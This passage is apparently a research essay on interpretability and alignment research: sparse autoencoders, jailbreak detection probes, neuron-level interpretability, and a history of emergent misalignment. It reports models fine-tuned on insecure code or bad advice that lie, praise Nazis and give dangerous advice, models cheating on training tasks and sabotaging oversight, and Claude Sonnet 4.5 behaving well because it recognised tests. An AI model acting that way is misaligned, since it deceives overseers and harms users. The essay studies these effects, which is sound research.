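The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises heavy use of the features. If c is zero, the autoencoder can reconstruct x very well with features that nobody can interpret. If c is large, only a few features are active at once, but the reconstruction leaves out more of x. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. One autoencoder on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has 24,576 features for a layer whose activity is a list of only 768 numbers.

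### The wave of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to name. In 2024, the company applied the method to one of its commercial models and strengthened a single feature until the model brought the Golden Gate Bridge into every conversation. Other teams designed new kinds of autoencoder and usually judged them by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active features.

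These scores were hard to interpret. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that the reconstructions were still poor. Replacing one layer's activity with the autoencoder's version usually left the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers obscured this by reporting prediction error on a linear scale, on which a damaging change to a good model can look small. Nanda agreed and replied that researchers didn't know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

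Later work suggests that the usual scores could be badly misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of these features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activity in important ways, but a team could clearly steadily improve reconstruction without getting much closer to the concepts it was looking for.

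### Tests against simple methods

By early 2025 only a few studies had shown autoencoders helping with a practical task, and most had examined a single example closely. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's team, published a more demanding test in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's request to an open model, Gemma 2, even when a jailbreak disguised it.

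They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of these examples only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding instruction in capital letters.

For comparison, Smith and colleagues used a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so they have to know what they are looking for, whereas an autoencoder finds its features without labels. Smith and colleagues expected that a detector using a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns, and so would detect new jailbreaks better.

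Detectors built on the autoencoder did worse than the probes, which were nearly perfect even on the new examples. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its own training data. One that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activity, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information that mattered.

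The autoencoders did help clean up the data. They showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences. The cleanup slightly disadvantaged the autoencoders in the comparison, because the probes might otherwise have relied on the formatting and failed on the new examples.

One failed task wouldn't have been enough to change the team's priorities, but other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that adding sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a set of simple detection methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong simple method for comparison.

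AxBench, a benchmark from early 2025, covered steering, which means changing a model's behaviour, for example by adding a direction to its internal activity. Autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model worked best. By the middle of 2026, another group had replied with a paper reporting that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering. The reply doesn't alter the results on detecting harmful requests, but it suggests that researchers could still have got more out of autoencoders when interest in them fell.

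### Why DeepMind's team changed direction

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained the team's decision more fully, writing that they had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and made "significant tactical errors". They had measured progress by reconstruction and the number of active features, and they think they would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 study, they learned little about whether autoencoders could make a model's activity interpretable in general.

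Researchers published many results in that time. They showed that the method still worked on very large models, and they found designs with better scores. But nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, so it was unclear whether the better scores made autoencoders more useful.

Nanda and colleagues also judged that autoencoders had limited uses. They consider autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal or its plans for text it has not yet written. When researchers already know what they want to study, they usually do better to build a dataset for it. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority because they didn't seem useful enough to justify how much the subfield was investing in them.

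This is quite different from fishing out, where we would expect early autoencoder research to have produced useful results with little effort and later research to have needed more. The team describes a measure that improved throughout but was little guide to usefulness. The first discoveries of hidden goals and plans may have been easier than later ones will be, but no one seems to have recorded the effort behind each. People also kept publishing. The yearly review of AI safety research still listed 44 outputs on sparse coding for 2025, and in June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson were developing a new kind of autoencoder at Anthropic (*Circuits Updates*, 2026).

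Smith and colleagues thought further work on autoencoders could be valuable if it focused on known flaws. They cited a fairly small change to the training method that had substantially reduced one of these flaws. They also speculated that the subfield had invested too much in autoencoders, which is a claim about crowding.

One later entrant's experience fits this account. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) describes becoming convinced that circuits built from autoencoder features would explain language models from end to end. Tan built a tool at a hackathon to display such circuits, worked on extending the method during a training programme run by Nanda, and looked for the circuit that makes a small model refuse requests. These efforts produced little, and Tan decided that existing autoencoders might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about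 circuits.

Tan had plenty of earlier work to build on, but it wasn't reliable enough to support much further research. Robustness researchers had the same problem when they built on defences that later broke. In Tan's view, the subfield lacked agreement about what a feature is or how to extract one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also concludes that the subfield's methods need conceptual as well as practical improvement. Someone working in a subfield in this state can feel that it is exhausted, because more hours on the existing method wouldn't supply a missing concept.

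Tan's account is weak evidence about other researchers' prospects. It covers only six months, and Tan also blames limited mentorship, poor self-management and a lack of enthusiasm for developing methods. Tan left to work with the researcher Owain Evans, a decision made harder by growing optimism about interpretability elsewhere. Soon afterwards, Tan was among those who first described emergent misalignment.

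### What early work made cheaper

Some products of the wave of sparse autoencoder research are still useful to newcomers. Google DeepMind released a large collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and by one estimate, reproducing them would cost over $200,000 in computing alone. A student can download these autoencoders, or look up features on Neuronpedia without running any code.

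Newer tools have spread in the same way, with researchers building on each other's work. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the J-lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Within a year, other researchers had improved it for a model's early layers, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had combined that improvement with their own and released the code, the finished lenses and an online demo. Anyone using the J-lens could switch to the new version without changing the rest of their experiment.

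Researchers also applied their skills elsewhere after they stopped working on autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction associated with recognising tests and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. They got the most effective direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

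Years of work on autoencoders therefore didn't produce the best tool for this problem. But people in the subfield had learned to alter a model's internal activity and check what happened, and a count of reusable results wouldn't include that skill.

AI agents have greatly reduced the human time needed for another part of the work. For *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in an open model up and then down, asked the model who it was each time, and had another model label the 884,736 replies. At one minute per reply, a person would need more than seven years of full-time work to label them all. No human has checked the labels. When the researchers repeated 580 of the clearest cases under slightly different conditions, 536 gave the same result each time.

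Much of this saving comes from general progress in AI. Interpretability researchers had to know which experiment to run, but labels would have become cheaper even if the subfield had discovered nothing since 2023. Robustness researchers benefited from better image generators in the same way. A fall in costs therefore doesn't show how much a subfield's own earlier results contributed.

### The return to neurons

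In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable after all. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped persuade the subfield of the opposite. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to be hidden among unrelated dog neurons, and this circuit introduced researchers to superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, and knows of no second published circuit that shows the same thing.

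Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function if we treat their positive and negative outputs separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

These figures come from different models and different tests, so they don't mean that neurons became fifty times easier to understand. Cammarata warns that the new figure depends on what counts as a single job and on how much weight to give weak activity. The older tests also gave different results from each other. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that in a 2022 test, a person could quickly find a clear explanation for 35% of neurons in an ordinary language model and 60% in one Anthropic had designed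 to be clearer.

Cammarata's work on image models shows that both the models and the methods for studying them had improved. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had seemed interpretable. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding ordinary architectural improvements that other people had developed to help deep networks learn. In that version, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. The original design still produces messy neurons, but Cammarata watched the worst ones develop during training and found that they had spread from one concept to closely related ones.

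A second Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim in more detail on one language model. Switching off the weakest 92% of the neuron activity under study raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also ran experiments and wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Another model could use these descriptions to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison passages were random, which makes the test easier.

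The results may look less encouraging in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron could be easy to understand while the whole computation became harder to follow. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some techniques to carry over.

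In November, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) went back to studying neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what makes each neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the Bible, which seem unrelated. In both cases it adds the name John, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Bible question is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

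*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including in models with emergent misalignment. For detection at least, the advice to try a simple trained classifier first still seems sound, though neurons have the advantage of needing no extra training or labelled examples.

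In 2024 a newcomer could reasonably have concluded that single neurons were not worth studying. Some of the later evidence for studying them depended on newer models, the J-lens and AI agents, so the newcomer could not easily have produced it. But rereading the 2019 circuit required none of these. It may have been an easy result that nobody found for years because most people who could have checked it were working on autoencoders. A few researchers did keep studying neurons, and inneratom-ai credits a group called Transluce with showing in November 2025 that small circuits of neurons could accurately explain a model's behaviour.

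Any claim that a research area has run out of easy results should therefore include a date and a list of the tools people had tried. It should also specify whether researchers ran out of results or decided that the approach rested on a mistake, because rechecking a few old experiments can overturn the second conclusion. This doesn't mean that abandoned questions are generally worth reopening. We hear about the return to neurons because it produced results, while people who reopen an old question and find nothing seldom write it up.

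The revival would most directly help with breaking whole networks into understandable parts, but it came as Anthropic's team was giving that aim less priority. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey says the change is mainly a response to what safety work now requires, because models have behaved badly in real incidents and become harder to monitor from their written reasoning. A newcomer taking up the older aim could have better tools than Tan had and perhaps less competition, but might wait much longer to see a result used.

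## Case history: emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment started with a single paper in February 2025, so we can trace how much work later results took and which earlier ones they relied on. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

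*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers. They were 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and these didn't become misaligned. They trained other control models on the same insecure code, but with user requests explaining that it was for educational purposes. Those models didn't seem to become misaligned either, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than its flaws.

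Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe the discovery of emergent misalignment as an accident in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict the result in a survey. The experiment was still cheap, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service and Betley and colleagues adapted their data from a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The result was easy in terms of time and money, but nobody listing the easy results of early 2025 would have included it. For that reason, its counterfactual value was probably high, although someone else fine-tuning models on bad data might have found it by accident later.

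### What a reproduction costs

The original insecure-code data produce little misalignment in smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on insecure code. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight original questions.

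Bad advice works much better. Schreiber and Goldstein cite results by James Chua and colleagues from June 2025, which cover both kinds of data in the same model:

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o (perhaps 200 billion parameters) | 20% on the eight questions, 6% on the 48 |
| Insecure code | Qwen3, 32 billion | 0% |
| Bad medical advice | Qwen3, 32 billion | about 42% |
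| Bad medical advice | Qwen3, 8 billion | 0–9% |

Schreiber and Goldstein misaligned all 12 of their models with their own medical data. The training can also be very simple. Domingues and colleagues cite work that produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change this kind of fine-tuning can make to a model. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used 1,247 harmful medical examples, about a fifth of the number of code examples in the first paper, and copied its training settings from a 2025 paper by Edward Turner and colleagues.

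Students were soon able to reproduce emergent misalignment: in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues report doing so in smaller open models with medical advice, during the final week of a training course. By June 2026, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* had used emergently misaligned models as one of several kinds of test model, training each of the smaller ones five times. Hubinger, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, values deliberately misaligned models as "a testing ground for iteration".

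Of the three histories, this one shows most clearly how earlier research makes later research easier. Newcomers already know that the effect exists, and they can use existing data that reliably produce it, questions that test for it and models that have it. They no longer need access to a very large model.

Some of the cheap reproductions may show a weaker effect, though. Reckless medical advice is close to the subject of questions about harm and safety, so a model trained on it that fails those questions has generalised less than a model trained on code that fails them. Only 7 of the 12 medically trained models also became less truthful.

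### New triggers

Domingues and colleagues collected 41 datasets that researchers had reported to cause emergent misalignment. All come from work first released in 2025. They include bad advice about cars, careers and extreme sports, wrong answers to mathematics problems, and examples of cheating on harmless tasks.

These follow-ups took their idea, and usually their test, from the first paper, but other researchers would probably have written most of them within months if these groups hadn't. In June 2025, Chua's group, Turner's group and a team at OpenAI all released papers on models trained on bad medical or health advice. Chua's and Turner's papers share a co-author, so they weren't fully independent, but three papers in one month suggest that this was the obvious next experiment.

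Other triggers were more surprising. In August 2025, two writers separately reported that harmless data could cause the effect. One used unpopular tastes in art and music, and the other used crude jokes about excrement. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* and found that 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers were misaligned, respectively, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used misaligned code. Researchers learned more from these results than they would have from another kind of bad advice, because the educational control had pointed towards malicious intent as the cause. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues have since found that training a model to stop refusing requests in one narrow area can also cause the effect.

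In the blog post *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, xplorer1, a late entrant, describes working with a small budget for rented computing and relying on datasets and methods that Turner's group had published. Before xplorer1 had run the first experiment, two new papers covered much of the plan, and xplorer1 switched to detecting the effect early in training. The published datasets had made the project affordable for everyone, as the shared tool does in the theory of later entrants.

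### Explanations that arrived together

OpenAI's June 2025 paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues), looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and measured which became more active after training on bad advice. They strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned models. Ten features could both cause and suppress misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team concluded that the training strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model had already learned.

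This work needed both the first paper and sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's team had begun to abandon three months earlier. That team still saw sparse autoencoders as useful for finding things nobody had known to look for, and this work is a good example.

Other researchers would have reached much of the conclusion without OpenAI. In the same month, Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that models trained on different datasets shared a direction for misalignment, which they found simply by comparing average activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several more papers that reached similar findings. OpenAI's summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), acknowledges "substantial concurrent research effort". But outsiders couldn't have examined GPT-4o's internal activity, so that part of the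 work probably depended on OpenAI.

Several teams reached the same answer, but Li and colleagues point out that Soligo's three datasets all consist of people asking for advice, which makes the agreement less convincing. In one open model, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it *more* misaligned. Changing the format of the data while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by about half on average.

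So some of the agreement in 2025 may have come from similar data. This resembles the streetlight effect, though here the shared datasets were what made the research easy. The overlap in data isn't enough to reject OpenAI's account, since Wang and colleagues found their main feature active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on code.

Researchers continued to duplicate each other's results in 2026. In June, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Li and colleagues reported much the same in August, using a specific measure. The more closely the original model's activity on a question resembled its activity on the training data, the more misaligned the answer was after fine-tuning.

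Papers with similar titles can overlap less than they seem to. Two papers from August and September 2026 trace emergent misalignment back to data, but they study different data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origins of the personas, while *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines which fine-tuning examples cause the misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also repeated an analysis like OpenAI's on four open models, where anyone can check it.

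Researchers still do not agree on what explains emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each explanation comes from a different mix of data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another.

### Preventions and their exceptions

Inoculation prompting is the best-known way to prevent emergent misalignment. Developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Training is less likely to make the model bad in general, because the examples show it doing only what it was asked to do. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a test in which this reduced misalignment from about 20% to 3%.

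The first paper's educational control already contained the idea, and *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) credits that paper with demonstrating it. Two other groups were working on the method at the same time. One was led by Tan, who had left interpretability and co-written the first paper. Anthropic's page on the method credits Tan's group with the name. Both groups used the name, so they had probably been in touch before publishing.

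If either group had stopped, the other would still have published the central idea, but their work differed. *Inoculation Prompting* measured whether models could still learn new skills, which Tan's group didn't do. Tan's group tested the method against hidden triggers. The third group applied the method during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) re-examined the educational control and found that it had been misleading. GPT-4.1 trained on that data did become misaligned, but only when a question contained cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was educational. Inoculation prompting and diluting the bad data also left models misaligned when such cues were present. For example, GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to the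 usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when told to answer inside a code template.

Testing the control this way required little more than rewording the questions, but nobody published such a test for fourteen months. The team that did included Betley and Owain Evans, two of the best-known researchers on the first paper. Like the return to neurons, it was a fairly easy result that researchers in an active subfield had overlooked, and it was more valuable than many of the new triggers published in between.

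Another early success now looks less certain. OpenAI reported that training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce its misalignment to 0%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an equally quick recovery in its own experiments, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that models could stay misaligned on questions with code-related cues even after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour.

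Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping training early. In five of the seven cases where insecure code caused misalignment, this prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught, but it never did so with medical advice. Newer methods don't always improve on older ones. In one test in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), ordinary inoculation prompting beat the new variant.

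### Realistic training

Few developers deliberately train a chatbot on bad advice, so the most important follow-ups look for the effect in normal training. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues tested a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments did show misaligned behavior on unrelated tests.

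Fewer other groups were likely to produce this result than a new dataset, since outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments. It has also taken more work to reproduce. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the process at Britain's AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. For one version they produced roughly 70,000 artificial documents describing ways to cheat, trained models on them, taught the models to follow instructions and then ran reinforcement learning on programming problems. They had to switch to harder problems and adjust the hints before the models cheated reliably.

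Even then, misalignment was inconsistent. In the runs Golechha and colleagues list, between 0% and 4.4% of answers to the first paper's questions were misaligned. In a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, one small model did so 71% of the time and another never did. They released their code and some of the trained models, so the next team should need far fewer resources, but they haven't yet made the effect reliable.

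### Do the newest papers add less?

Researchers probably learn less from new triggers than they did in mid-2025. Once they had seen emergent misalignment after training models on bad advice, harmless preferences and cheating, another dataset was unlikely to change anyone's mind about how widespread it was. This fits the idea that a research area has a short list of obvious questions, which researchers work through quickly.

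The other kinds of work don't show a clear decline. Papers from 2025 made possible several of the most useful papers of 2026, which correct or limit the earlier claims. Measurement has improved too. Domingues and colleagues replaced the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination. Of the pairs of fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on the original eight questions, 68% differed substantially on at least one behaviour.

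These papers often took more work than the first one. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated over a million answers, and Domingues and colleagues compared 104 fine-tuned models on about 3,200 test items. The standard of evidence has risen, so the extra work doesn't necessarily mean that research productivity has fallen. Someone on a course can now meet the old standard in a week.

Newer models may also be more resistant to the effect. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest that Domingues and colleagues tested, barely changed after any of the 13 kinds of training, perhaps because their fine-tuning method doesn't reach much of its unusual architecture. If future models resist the effect, papers about it could become less valuable even if good questions remain.

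Less than two years of history shows that reproduction became easier and that several teams often reached similar results at about the same time. Counting simultaneous papers may understate the duplication, because people who drop a project after somebody else publishes it aren't counted. The history is much weaker evidence that newer work is worth less. Nobody recorded the hours spent on each result, and the flaw in the educational control shows that a paper's value can change more than a year after publication. The first paper is also an unfair benchmark, since any result big enough to start a subfield will tend to look bigger than the ones that follow.

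Emergent misalignment is also unusual because it grew into a subfield. A surprising effect rarely attracts enough researchers for that if it is expensive to reproduce or disappears in other models, so an area is more likely to have a history like this one to study if its costs fell. Researchers also choose such work for its prospects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, for example, describes studying personas as "especially tractable". A fairer sample would include every surprising result that alignment researchers published in early 2025, regardless of what happened next, and would record what each one later cost to reproduce and which ones nobody managed to reproduce.
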